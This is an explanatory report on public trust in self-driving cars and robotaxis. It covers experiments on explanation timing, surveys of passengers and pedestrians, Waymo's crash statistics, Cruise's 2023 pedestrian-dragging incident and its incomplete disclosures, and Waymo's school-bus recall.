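The timing of explanations matters as well as accuracy. In a 2019 experiment at the University of Michigan, 32 people rode in a driving simulator on urban, highway and rural routes. *Are you ready to trust a self-driving car?* (Thomas-Michigan) illustrates the car's options with an accident that has blocked the road ahead. The car can take another route without explanation, explain the change afterwards, announce it in advance, or ask the passenger whether to take the next exit.

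People reported more trust when the explanation came before the car's action. Explanations given afterwards did little for trust, according to Lionel Robert, one of the researchers. He compared the car to a friend who is running late and would do better to call ahead than to apologize on arrival.

An explanation given before the car acts tells passengers the cause and also keeps the action from startling them, which an explanation afterwards cannot do. Preventing the surprise may matter more than giving the cause. Advance notice also lets passengers check whether the car does what it announced. If it announces that it will leave at the next exit and then drives past it, they know that something is wrong.

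The most alarming maneuvers are often too sudden to explain in advance, such as braking for a child who steps out from behind a van. Advance explanations suit detours and planned lane changes. Passengers probably need an explanation more after an emergency stop, but the Michigan result suggests that an explanation given then will do less for their trust.

The advance explanations didn't significantly reduce anxiety or mental workload. Robert found this surprising, because trust and calm usually occur together. The result is also a reason to distinguish trust from comfort, since someone can expect a car to do the right thing and still be tense.

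How an explanation affects trust may also depend on how dangerous the situation is. *Information vs situation* (2025), a paper from Uppsala University, describes an experiment by Ha and colleagues (2020) that varied both the explanation and the level of risk. In low-risk situations, trust was highest when the explanation gave a cause and lowest when there was no explanation. In high-risk situations, the order reversed. This may be because explaining a near miss draws attention to how close it was, in which case passengers who got no explanation may have been more trusting only because they knew less.

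The Uppsala researchers' own study asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine themselves in an automated car. Some saw a simple display, much like an ordinary navigation screen, and others saw a detailed one that showed what information the car was processing and what it would do next. In one scenario, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street with no obstacle in view, and then a school appeared from behind some trees.

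The amount of information significantly affected both trust and comfort. A passenger with the simple display would not have known why the car was slowing until the school came into view, though slowing was correct from the start. An accurate explanation could reduce undertrust in this case. But the car also behaved sensibly in the other scenario, when another vehicle cut in on a highway, so the study could not show whether a detailed display would help people notice bad driving.

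### Trust in cars that perform at different levels

To find out whether people's trust is well calibrated, researchers have to vary how well the car performs. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 people 30 videos in which an automated car might need the driver to take over. The system was accurate 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. The researchers had first led some participants to trust the system too much and others too little.

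Both groups quickly adjusted their stated trust in line with the system's accuracy, but their behavior still depended on whether they had started from overtrust or undertrust. People may therefore change their opinion of a system faster than their behavior toward it.

The result is encouraging because it suggests that repeated feedback can calibrate trust, but it may not apply to robotaxi passengers. A system that is wrong 5% to 30% of the time gives people many errors to learn from, while a robotaxi passenger may take a hundred rides without a serious one. The participants were also in the position of drivers, who have a reason to watch for errors because they may have to take over.

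### Riding with other people

Passengers who get no explanation from the car may look to each other for one. *When Three Share the Ride* reports a virtual reality experiment with 36 people, in groups of three, who had never been passengers in an automated vehicle. Each group took four ten-minute rides. The car drove itself on two, and a member of the group drove on the other two. Some rides included only a routine highway exit, while others were more urgent, with a roadblock and a flipped car in the way.

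Passengers held down a button whenever they lost trust, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each ride.

| Ride | Average trust | Time holding the button |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, routine | 3.71 | 33 seconds |
| Automated, urgent | 4.10 | 15 seconds |
| Human driver, routine | 4.54 | 9 seconds |
| Human driver, urgent | 4.67 | 7 seconds |

People pressed the button significantly longer on the routine automated ride than on any other, although danger might be expected to reduce trust. Perhaps passengers could see a flipped car and understand why their own car was steering around it, while nothing visible explained how it chose its route on the routine ride. In discussions afterwards, eight of the 12 groups talked about uncertainty over the car's navigation, and eight mentioned missing or unclear signals, such as turn signals. But the two routes differed in more than urgency, so this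 is only one possible interpretation.

The higher trust in human drivers may not have been well calibrated. The driver was another participant, driving a simulated car with a game controller's wheel and pedals, and passengers had no obvious reason to expect this person to drive better than the software. Knowing who was in control and being able to talk to that person may have reassured them.

The groups talked about the car's behavior more than anything else. In a real robotaxi, this could help if one passenger noticed a hazard that explained a sudden stop. But three people who don't know the reason can also convince each other of a wrong explanation. The experiment included no solo rides for comparison.

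### What a passenger can do with an explanation

Feng separates the roles of people in a car. A robotaxi passenger can say where to go and how, and can discuss the ride with the car, but does not have to be ready to take over the driving. An explanation therefore serves a different purpose for a passenger than for a driver, who could use one to prepare to steer. Even for drivers, the benefit is uncertain. In *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a simulator experiment with 64 people, a display that gave explanations did not significantly shorten the time drivers took to regain control.

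An explanation can also help passengers decide what to do during and after a ride. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane, a passenger who knows that it is waiting for a fire engine will probably stay inside. If its sensors have failed, calling for help or getting out on the side away from traffic may be safer. After the ride, a passenger who knows the cause can avoid situations in which the car performs badly, for example by taking a bus when the route passes through roadworks. These decisions require specific information, so a message such as "We are working to resolve the issue" would not help.

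No explanation could have let Slade do much while the car was moving at speed. He needed someone to stop it. An explanation such as "driving in closed lane" might at least have shown him that the car was not following some plan he couldn't see, but it might also have frightened him more.

*Human-AI Interaction in Vehicles During Safety-critical Events*, a 2026 dissertation at the University of Washington, is about how to communicate with passengers at such moments. Its six studies began with interviews with owners of partly automated cars about what information and controls they would expect during a failure. A simulator experiment then tested a single fixed message after a failure, and the results suggested a need for more interaction than such alerts provide. Social media posts by people who had ridden in automated vehicles led to a similar conclusion, that in unsafe situations the car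 should respond as a human driver would, particularly by speaking.

The project then developed a prototype that monitors passengers' language and responds to their emotions. It also worked with participants to design ways of communicating in an emergency, and tested these in a simulator against fixed messages and standard AI responses. The aim was to calibrate passengers' trust as well as reassure them.

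These aims can conflict. A calm voice would help a passenger frightened by a correct emergency stop, but in Slade's car it might have reduced fear that was warranted. Feng raises the related concern that a successful conversation after a failure could restore people's acceptance of a car before its driving has improved. To avoid this, the voice would have to be less reassuring when the car was in trouble, which requires the car's software to detect the trouble.

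Passengers can like an automated car and still want it to do something unsafe, so asking how satisfied they are won't reveal this. Feng describes research on passengers negotiating with an automated car, in which favorable ratings accompanied attempts to get around the car's refusal to speed.

Much practical advice nevertheless treats more trust as the goal. The US Department of Transportation's *Prioritize Reliability and Safety in Design to Foster Situation Trust* (2026) draws lessons from an online survey of 205 people in Germany about automated taxis. People's stated willingness to risk using one was most strongly associated with their trust in the technology in a given situation. The survey did not measure whether anyone boarded, and the polls about the 737 MAX show that stated willingness can differ greatly from behavior.

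The department recommends rigorous testing, open communication about safety records, and ways for passengers to give feedback during or after a ride. It also advises companies to work with reputable organizations, such as established car makers, so that people's trust in them extends to the taxis. Such a partnership could raise trust in a dangerous taxi as easily as in a safe one. A published safety record is more useful for helping people match their trust to the actual risk, and they can consult it before their first ride.

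## Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who share the road with robotaxis

A pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi has not chosen to use it. In *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026) compared people in this position with passengers by surveying 811 San Francisco Bay Area residents who had encountered robotaxis in everyday life. Of these, 376 had ridden in one, and 435 had encountered them only as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers.

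| | Passengers | Non-passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the cars to be safe | 82% | 43–45% |
| Worry about a system malfunction | 45% | 63% of pedestrians and cyclists |
| Worry about unpredictable human behavior | About 55% | About 55% |

In the whole sample, 61% trusted the cars to be safe, compared with 13% of people nationally. But nearly half of the sample were passengers, which is probably far more than in the general population. If only 5% had been passengers and each group's answers had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 46%, still more than three times the national figure.

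Guirado and colleagues think passengers may worry less about malfunctions because they have seen how robotaxis perform. They also suggest that living among the cars may lead even people who never ride in them to trust them more, though they acknowledge that Bay Area residents may have differed from other Americans to begin with.

### Whether riding makes people trust the cars

Guirado and colleagues questioned people only once, so the gap in trust between passengers and non-passengers could exist even if nobody's trust had ever changed, because people who already trusted robotaxis would have been more willing to ride in one.

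In the survey, about 500 of the 811 people trusted the cars, and about 62% of those had ridden in one, compared with about 22% of the roughly 310 who did not trust them. If riding had no effect on trust, people who trusted robotaxis would need to have been about three times as likely to become passengers, or about five times as likely in a population where only 5% ride. Neither ratio seems far-fetched, since people can decline to use the service.

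Pedestrians' trust also seems to depend partly on their earlier attitudes. In interviews with 32 pedestrians who had encountered Uber's self-driving cars, reported in *A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles*, trust was associated with favorable views of technology and of the company's brand.

Worry about human behavior was equally common in every group, which suggests that passengers weren't just more optimistic people. This doesn't show that experience made them worry less about the software, because their choice to ride could produce the same pattern. Someone who fears that the software will fail has a good reason to avoid robotaxis, but fear of reckless drivers doesn't give the same reason, since they are a risk in any taxi.

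Physical vulnerability probably doesn't explain much of the gap in trust. A car protects drivers but not pedestrians, yet trust hardly varied among non-passengers. Control is not an obvious explanation either, because neither passengers nor cyclists can steer the robotaxi, though passengers can ask it to stop.

Experience probably explains some of the gap, since trust also rose among the first-time riders in Guangzhou. The Berkeley figures cannot show how much of the gap it explains.

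### Surveys in Los Angeles and London

Living among robotaxis does not seem to be enough to make people trust them. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had driven 67 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between February and May. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any means of transport in the survey. In the past year, 5% had used a driverless service.

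This result makes it harder to attribute the Bay Area's high trust to the presence of robotaxis alone. It doesn't contradict the Berkeley survey, which covered only people who had encountered the cars. Many residents of Los Angeles County may rarely see one, and the two surveys asked different questions.

In Los Angeles, about 23% of people rated robotaxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. Robotaxis got a low rating for crash safety, but the USC researchers could not tell whether this reflected distrust of Waymo's technology or of how other drivers would react to it. Guirado and colleagues asked about the two worries separately in the Bay Area and found that both were common.

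In June 2026, YouGov polled 1,053 adults in London for the Greater London Authority, the city's regional government. The authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports that 42% opposed the use of robotaxis in London and 29% supported it. When asked to choose up to three main concerns, people most often chose whether the vehicle could respond to unexpected situations (48%), the risk of collisions (41%) and technical failure (39%).

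Londoners were describing what they expected, because companies were still only testing their cars there. No fully driverless passenger service had yet launched anywhere in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026). Someone could also oppose robotaxis while thinking they drive well, for example because of job losses, which a quarter of Londoners named as a concern.

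Distrust of self-driving cars may not be permanent. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most people felt uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as those with human drivers. By surveying the same Londoners again after a robotaxi service opens, researchers could separate the effect of riding in the cars from the effect of already trusting them, which the Berkeley survey could not do.

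### Crossing in front of robotaxis for 20 minutes

In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured the same people twice. They recruited 33 people who lived near a zebra crossing with no traffic light, in a part of China where commercial robotaxis operate. Each participant spent 20 minutes crossing the road as many times as they safely could. The traffic included buses, trucks, ordinary cars and robotaxis, and a Pony.ai robotaxi drove back and forth so that participants would meet it repeatedly. The experimenters introduced this car as fully unmanned, although a safety driver, who never intervened, sat in the front.

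Participants trusted automated vehicles more after the crossings than before. Their trust after the crossings was also more closely related to their answers to a questionnaire about interacting with such cars, for example whether they felt safe crossing in front of one. Chang and colleagues suggest that good experiences had strengthened people's earlier impressions. But participants filled in the questionnaire only after the crossings, so their answers may reflect how the crossings had gone.

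People who admitted to careless habits, such as crossing without checking the traffic, trusted the cars more, as did people who seldom gave way. Chang and colleagues attribute this to careless pedestrians having more chances to see that a car will stop. A pedestrian who waves the car through learns little about whether it would have stopped.

This explanation is plausible, but the 20 minutes of crossing provide little evidence for it. If it were right, careless participants should have gained more trust than careful ones during the experiment, but Chang and colleagues found no significant difference. The careless participants may have learned to trust the cars in earlier encounters, since they lived nearby, or they may worry less about traffic in general. If the explanation does hold in everyday life, the most cautious people get the least feedback on how the cars perform, and their distrust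 could last a long time even if the cars are safe.

The cars in the experiment always responded safely, so participants had some reason to trust them more. The experiment therefore can't show how pedestrians respond to a failure, or whether participants would have noticed a slightly less reliable car. Chang and colleagues leave failures and near-crashes to future research, and causing them on a public road would be hard to justify.

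Pedestrians can mistake an automated vehicle's normal behavior for a malfunction. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), people walked among several automated vehicles, and one participant said a car stopping to give way could look as if it had malfunctioned. Some people waited for all the vehicles to pass, while others hurried to get out of the way. Trust was higher when the vehicles projected their intended paths, but nine participants had trouble reading the projections quickly when a vehicle changed what it was doing.

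A projected path shows a pedestrian where the car is about to go, but not why it is stopping. Knowing where the car will go is more useful to someone about to step into the road. The projection could also encourage too much trust. *It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which some pedestrians crossed sooner when a car had an external display.

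### Stuck cars and empty driver's seats

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 people who regularly encountered driverless cars in US cities. A recruitment agency found most of them, but seven came from an online forum for people interested in self-driving cars, and some were frequent passengers. The figures below count the people who brought up a topic, so they don't measure how common a view is among the public.

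Twenty-seven participants, more than half, described cars that stopped or got stuck, sometimes blocking emergency vehicles. Seven mentioned cars that stopped suddenly and then moved off again. Eighteen said they were unsure what a car would do next, while ten found the cars predictable. One participant complained that the cars "stop in places that human drivers wouldn't stop".

People can often resolve this uncertainty by looking at a human driver. Thirty-one participants talked about making eye contact with human drivers, and nine said they did the same with the automated car. One said they searched for a human face out of habit. Twenty were unsure whether the cars had detected them. A cyclist described a car that kept coming: "I felt really powerless because I couldn't communicate with it." The cyclist thought shouting or ringing a bell would have had some effect on a human driver.

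Pedestrians know from eye contact that a driver has seen them, but many drivers don't look, and those who do can still drive on. One participant, whom human drivers had hit twice in San Francisco, felt safer around robotaxis: "I know it won't hit, that's for sure."

People also changed how they behaved. Nineteen became more cautious around the cars, 17 waited for them to pass, and 15 kept a greater distance. Ten people described taking advantage of the cars, for example by cutting in front of them or stepping into the road to make them brake. One waited until the last second before stepping off the curb. Another cycled slower and slower in front of a car from Cruise, a different robotaxi company, until the car stopped.

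Stepping out at the last second is overtrust, however good the car's software is. At 25 miles an hour, a car braking firmly on a dry road needs about 30 feet to stop, even if it reacts instantly. The pedestrian also has to be right that the car is automated. Seven participants said automated cars could be hard to tell apart from others, such as those that collect images for maps.

Distrust of one automated driving system can also spread to another. Twenty-eight participants mentioned reports of fatal accidents, mostly involving Tesla's partly automated cars. Those accidents are weak evidence about how a Waymo drives, but a pedestrian may not know that the two systems differ.

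A few people had more direct evidence. One jogger described a turning car that did not slow down or pause as they crossed a side street. The same jogger no longer worried about crossing in front of automated cars, because the cars had stopped "time and time again". This confidence could be complacency, but it may also be reasonable after so many good encounters.

### How often robotaxis injure pedestrians and cyclists

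When Waymo announced plans for London, Cycling UK's *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* accepted that the cars could make their occupants safer but asked whether they would do the same for people walking and cycling. The most detailed figures come from Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It compared its injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

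| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Luck is unlikely to explain differences this large. Waymo had seven pedestrian crashes, and its long-run average over that distance is probably no higher than about 14. Waymo raised the human figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, human drivers would be expected to have roughly 63 pedestrian crashes over the same distance, still nine times Waymo's count.

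The comparison covers only crashes in which something or someone touched the Waymo car. If a cyclist swerved around a stalled robotaxi and another car hit them, the crash would not count. Waymo leaves such crashes out because police data on human drivers leave them out too. This is fair as long as robotaxis and human drivers cause them equally often, which may not be true, since people describe robotaxis as getting stuck and stopping unexpectedly.

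The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They had 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS did not give separate results for pedestrians and cyclists, so the evidence for those groups comes from Waymo's own calculations, which other researchers can repeat using the company's public data.

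IIHS also could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. When pedestrians hear that "robotaxis" are safe, the claim is based only on Waymo's cars.

Figures for all injuries can make robotaxis look safer partly because an empty car has no passengers to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with the US road-safety regulator. About half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimated that this accounted for about 42% of the difference between robotaxis and human-driven cars in how often crashes above a certain severity injured someone. Injury figures for pedestrians and cyclists largely avoid this problem because an empty car can injure them as easily as a full one.

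People driving behind a robotaxi seem to benefit less. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected. These made up about half of all its injury crashes. In most rear-end crashes, the robotaxi seems to be the car in front. According to *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

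One possible reason is that drivers behind a robotaxi do not expect it to stop. But a car can do much less to prevent a crash from behind than a crash in front, so the benefit would probably be smaller even if robotaxis braked exactly as people do.

Jang also found that when a robotaxi and another vehicle going the same way sideswiped each other, the robotaxi was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. This fits the complaints about stuck cars, although some of the robotaxis may have stopped for an ordinary reason, such as letting a passenger out.

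Someone who wants to know what happened in a particular crash can read a public description, but the company wrote it. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact indicated that the robotaxi struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model concluded this in only seven of them. Jang attributes the difference to how the companies framed their accounts.

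### Whether distrust of the cars is mistaken

A Waymo is probably no more likely to injure someone than a human driver is, at least in the cities where it has driven most. In Los Angeles, Waymo reports 65% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, yet residents rated driverless cars lower for crash safety than every other means of transport. That looks like undertrust, even if some of the people who did not call the cars safe had no opinion.

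The Berkeley percentages are harder to judge because no crash rate determines what share of people should trust the cars. The 44% figure is the share of non-passengers who trust them, not a rating of how safe they think the cars are. If "safe" means less likely than a human driver to hurt someone, most passengers were right and more than half of the non-passengers were wrong. But a cyclist could accept all of Waymo's figures and still distrust the cars because they are hard to predict.

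A cyclist following a car at 15 miles an hour covers 22 feet every second. Behind a human driver, the cyclist might see a ball roll into the road and be ready to brake before the car does. If a robotaxi brakes for something the cyclist cannot see, the cyclist gets no such warning, and needs 22 more feet of space for each second of warning lost. A cyclist who keeps that distance may never get hurt, so the injury rate stays low even though the cyclist was right not to expect the robotaxi to behave like a human-driven car.

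Injury rates depend on how careful other road users are, as well as on how the robotaxi drives. Suppose a robotaxi fails to give way in one of every 10,000 crossings, and each failure injures a pedestrian who steps out without checking but not one who waits for the car to stop. If 90% of pedestrians wait, the car injures someone once in 100,000 crossings. A pedestrian who reads that figure and stops waiting faces a risk of one in 10,000, ten times higher.

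Pedestrians are careful around human drivers too, so their caution would bias the comparison only if they treated robotaxis differently. Nordhoff's interviews suggest that some people are more careful around robotaxis, while others jump out in front of them. The extra caution would make the cars look safer than they are, and the jumping out would make them look less safe. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but pedestrians would have to behave very differently around robotaxis to explain a 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries.

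Londoners have another reason to hesitate because they must judge the cars by their record in other cities. The London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that results from the United States would apply to London's complex road network. Even within the United States, IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, which is denser. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but its figure covers a longer period and a different kind of crash, and is adjusted for the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

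The committee also heard that hesitant driving and unexpected maneuvers were causing risk. Injury statistics include such behavior only when it ends in a crash. To judge whether people are right to call the cars unpredictable, researchers would need to compare how often robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets brake hard or stop in a traffic lane for no reason that others can see.

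## The Cruise collision of October 2023 and the company's account of it

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, as did Waymo. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, partly because of the car's behavior and partly because the company had left out information when it described the crash.

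Much of the detail comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators and the press. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of those regulators. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The messages and times quoted in the report are therefore better evidence than its conclusions about anyone's intentions.

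### Why the car moved again

Shortly before 9:30 p.m., a woman stepped into a crosswalk against the signal and paused in the path of a Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car carrying no passengers. The Nissan's driver, whom the police considered most at fault, drove away.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed what the Cruise car did next. Only a redacted version is public, but CGTN (2024) reported the main findings. The car could not have predicted the first collision. It detected the Nissan hitting the woman and slowed slightly, a fraction of a second before hitting her itself. The software then lost track of her because she had fallen and most of her body was outside the view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

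The car could have stayed there, but its software classified the frontal impact as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull over to the curb. The car was already in the lane next to the curb, but the software did not detect this because of an error in its estimate of the car's position. The car drove about another 20 feet at nearly 8 miles an hour, dragging the woman, who survived with serious injuries.

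Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, when a stationary car could cause a second crash, but the Cruise robotaxi pulled over because it had misidentified the situation. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better, according to Fox Business's *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

Although they were called operators, Cruise's remote staff in Arizona had no time to stop the car from pulling over after the collision. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one of them remembered seeing and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Cruise told regulators that the car had moved on its own and that the staff gave input only after its final stop.

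### What Cruise knew and what it told people

Cruise's communications team wrote its first statement to reporters just after midnight. The team did not yet know that one sentence in it was misleading: "The AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian."

At 3:45 a.m., an engineer posted in the company's emergency channel that the car seemed to have moved one or two car lengths after the impact, and told a colleague he believed the woman was underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. Half an hour later, employees had a 45-second video showing the dragging.

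Senior leaders then discussed whether to correct the public statement. One person told Quinn Emanuel that the leaders decided against it because they thought editing the statement would hurt the company's credibility. Staff kept giving reporters the sentence about the complete stop well into the afternoon, and several outlets published it. The sentence had been an honest mistake at midnight, but by the afternoon senior communications staff knew it was wrong.

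Different audiences got different accounts:

| Audience | When | What Cruise told or showed them |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | October 2 and 3 | A video that ended before the dragging, and the statement about a complete stop |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator | October 3, 10:30 a.m. | A video that cut out before the car moved again; Cruise sent the full video three hours later |
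| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the permit | October 3, 11:30 a.m. | Probably the full video, over a poor connection, with no mention of the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire officials | October 3, 3:30 p.m. | The full video several times, and answers about the second movement |
| California Public Utilities Commission | October 3 and 19 | A phone call that left out the second movement, then the full video and a written account that left out the dragging |
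| The public | October 24 | A blog post that disclosed the dragging |

Cruise employees had planned to play the video without commentary and answer any questions. They knew that the car's movement mattered most, and it is listed as the "Biggest issue candidly" in notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting. But when the video failed and nobody asked about the movement, the employees did not mention it.

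DMV officials later said they had never seen the car's second movement. All but one of the Cruise employees at that meeting said they had shown the full video, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer could not settle the question. Even over a perfect connection, the video would have shown that the car moved, which Lee and See would class as information about performance, but not that the software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side one.

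Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although the agency requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and Cruise stated in the ten-day update that there was nothing new. It added the dragging only in its third report, on November 3, after GM had pressed it to do so.

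On October 6, Forbes reported that a local politician had said the car dragged the woman 20 feet. Forbes had asked Cruise about this the day before, but the company chose not to respond, hoping to avoid more coverage.

Cruise's leaders wanted people to know that a human driver had caused the crash, which was true but missing from early news reports. But it was more useful for people on the street, such as a bystander kneeling beside the car to help, to know that a Cruise car might start moving again after hitting someone. On October 3, engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. The cars kept running for another three weeks, and for most of that time the company did not correct its statement about the complete stop.

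### The suspension and the end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, saying that the car's behavior raised doubts about whether the fleet could respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had made this harder for the department to judge by failing to disclose the second movement. Days later, Cruise paused driverless service everywhere. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles for what NHTSA records as a defect in post-collision behavior. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car still.

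Eleven employees who had been involved in the briefings left, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. The following month it offered the utilities commission $75,000 to settle a case that carried a possible fine of $1.5 million (Fortune, 2024). The commission approved a settlement of $112,500 in June 2024. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September over the incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise agreed with federal prosecutors to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

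That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The firm's best argument was that Cruise would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video on October 3 if it had wanted to hide the dragging. But several employees described colleagues' relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one recalled a colleague saying something like "we dodged a bullet".

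On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the decision is an imperfect measure of how much trust the company had lost.

### Trust in the car, the company and the regulator

Someone following these events could have lost trust in the car, in Cruise's honesty or in the regulators, and each loss would require different evidence.

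Cruise counted the collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates would injure a pedestrian about once every three million miles, or once or twice over the distance Cruise had driven. Cruise's record was therefore too short to show whether its cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

The cause was more informative. Every car had the fault, but it could matter only after a collision, such as one with a person low on the ground in front of the car. Someone who knew this could reasonably have trusted the cars' ordinary driving as much as before, while keeping well away from one that had just hit something. People also had some reason for wider doubts, because NHTSA was looking into public reports of two other Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

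The loss of trust in Cruise's honesty had wider effects, because the company was the source of both the five-million-mile record and the assurance that the new software would have kept the car still. People who stopped believing Cruise also lost most of the evidence they could have used to judge its cars, and a software update could not fix that.

Some officials felt deceived. At a meeting on October 16, a DMV representative said Cruise had misled the department, and a California Highway Patrol official later told a Cruise executive that his colleagues felt "punked". These remarks are better evidence about trust than the suspension is, but they come from a few officials, through the recollections and messages of Cruise employees.

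The public's trust in the regulators is the hardest to assess. NHTSA had the full video on October 3, yet residents seem to have learned of the dragging from a politician and a magazine. A resident could have concluded that the agencies kept quiet about a danger or, after the suspension, that they were willing to act. The suspension reflects the DMV's judgment of Cruise, so it isn't evidence of what anyone thought of the DMV.

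### Whether one failure counts against other systems

When Vogt called the DMV's director to try to prevent the suspension, he asked whether this was what they wanted to do "for the industry". The suspension applied only to Cruise, and Waymo went on to expand. The public may not distinguish between companies as clearly, since many of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed about robotaxis brought up Tesla's accidents.

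The best experimental evidence on this kind of generalization concerns government offices. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had dropped from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

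The average was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was similar in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. Scores on a test of knowledge about AI had no detectable effect.

Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that people think algorithms are alike. In another study, participants rated algorithms as much more similar to one another than they rated people doing the same work, and this statistically accounted for most of the effect. When participants were told that different contractors had built the states' algorithms, which had very little in common, the average for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person.

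Whether people generalized too much is less certain. No group read about a success or about no failure, so the studies compare two reactions to failure without measuring how much either failure changed people's views. People may have learned too little from the human's mistakes. There is also no way to convert a rating of 5.32 into an error rate and check it. Telling participants that the algorithms had little in common also came close to telling them what to conclude.

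People expected a second algorithm to do better if a person would make the final decision (an average of 4.30 against 5.39). Cruise's cars also had people watching them, and that did not help the woman in San Francisco. A company that advertises its remote staff could therefore calm fears without making its cars safer, much as an explanation raised trust in a bad decision aid in Dzindolet's experiments.

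Participants also generalized less from a failure when they read that a brand, rather than an algorithm, was responsible. They rated a second brand's chance of failing at 4.21, compared with 5.14 for a second algorithm. By that logic, "Cruise dragged a woman" might damage Waymo less than "a robotaxi dragged a woman". But the experiment was about unemployment benefits, and participants assumed that people had made the brand's decisions, which few would assume about a driverless car.

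Cruise and Waymo wrote their software separately, so a fault in one company's code was no reason to expect the same fault in the other's. But both companies had to program their cars to avoid blocking traffic. Someone who concluded from the Cruise crash that a stopped robotaxi might start moving again at the wrong moment would have been right about Waymo two years later.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

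Traffic in the United States generally has to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause. The cars had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. As in the Cruise crash, a rule for getting out of the way overrode a correct stop.

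NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus. Children were getting off at the time, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and the company updated the software in all affected cars between November 5 and 17.

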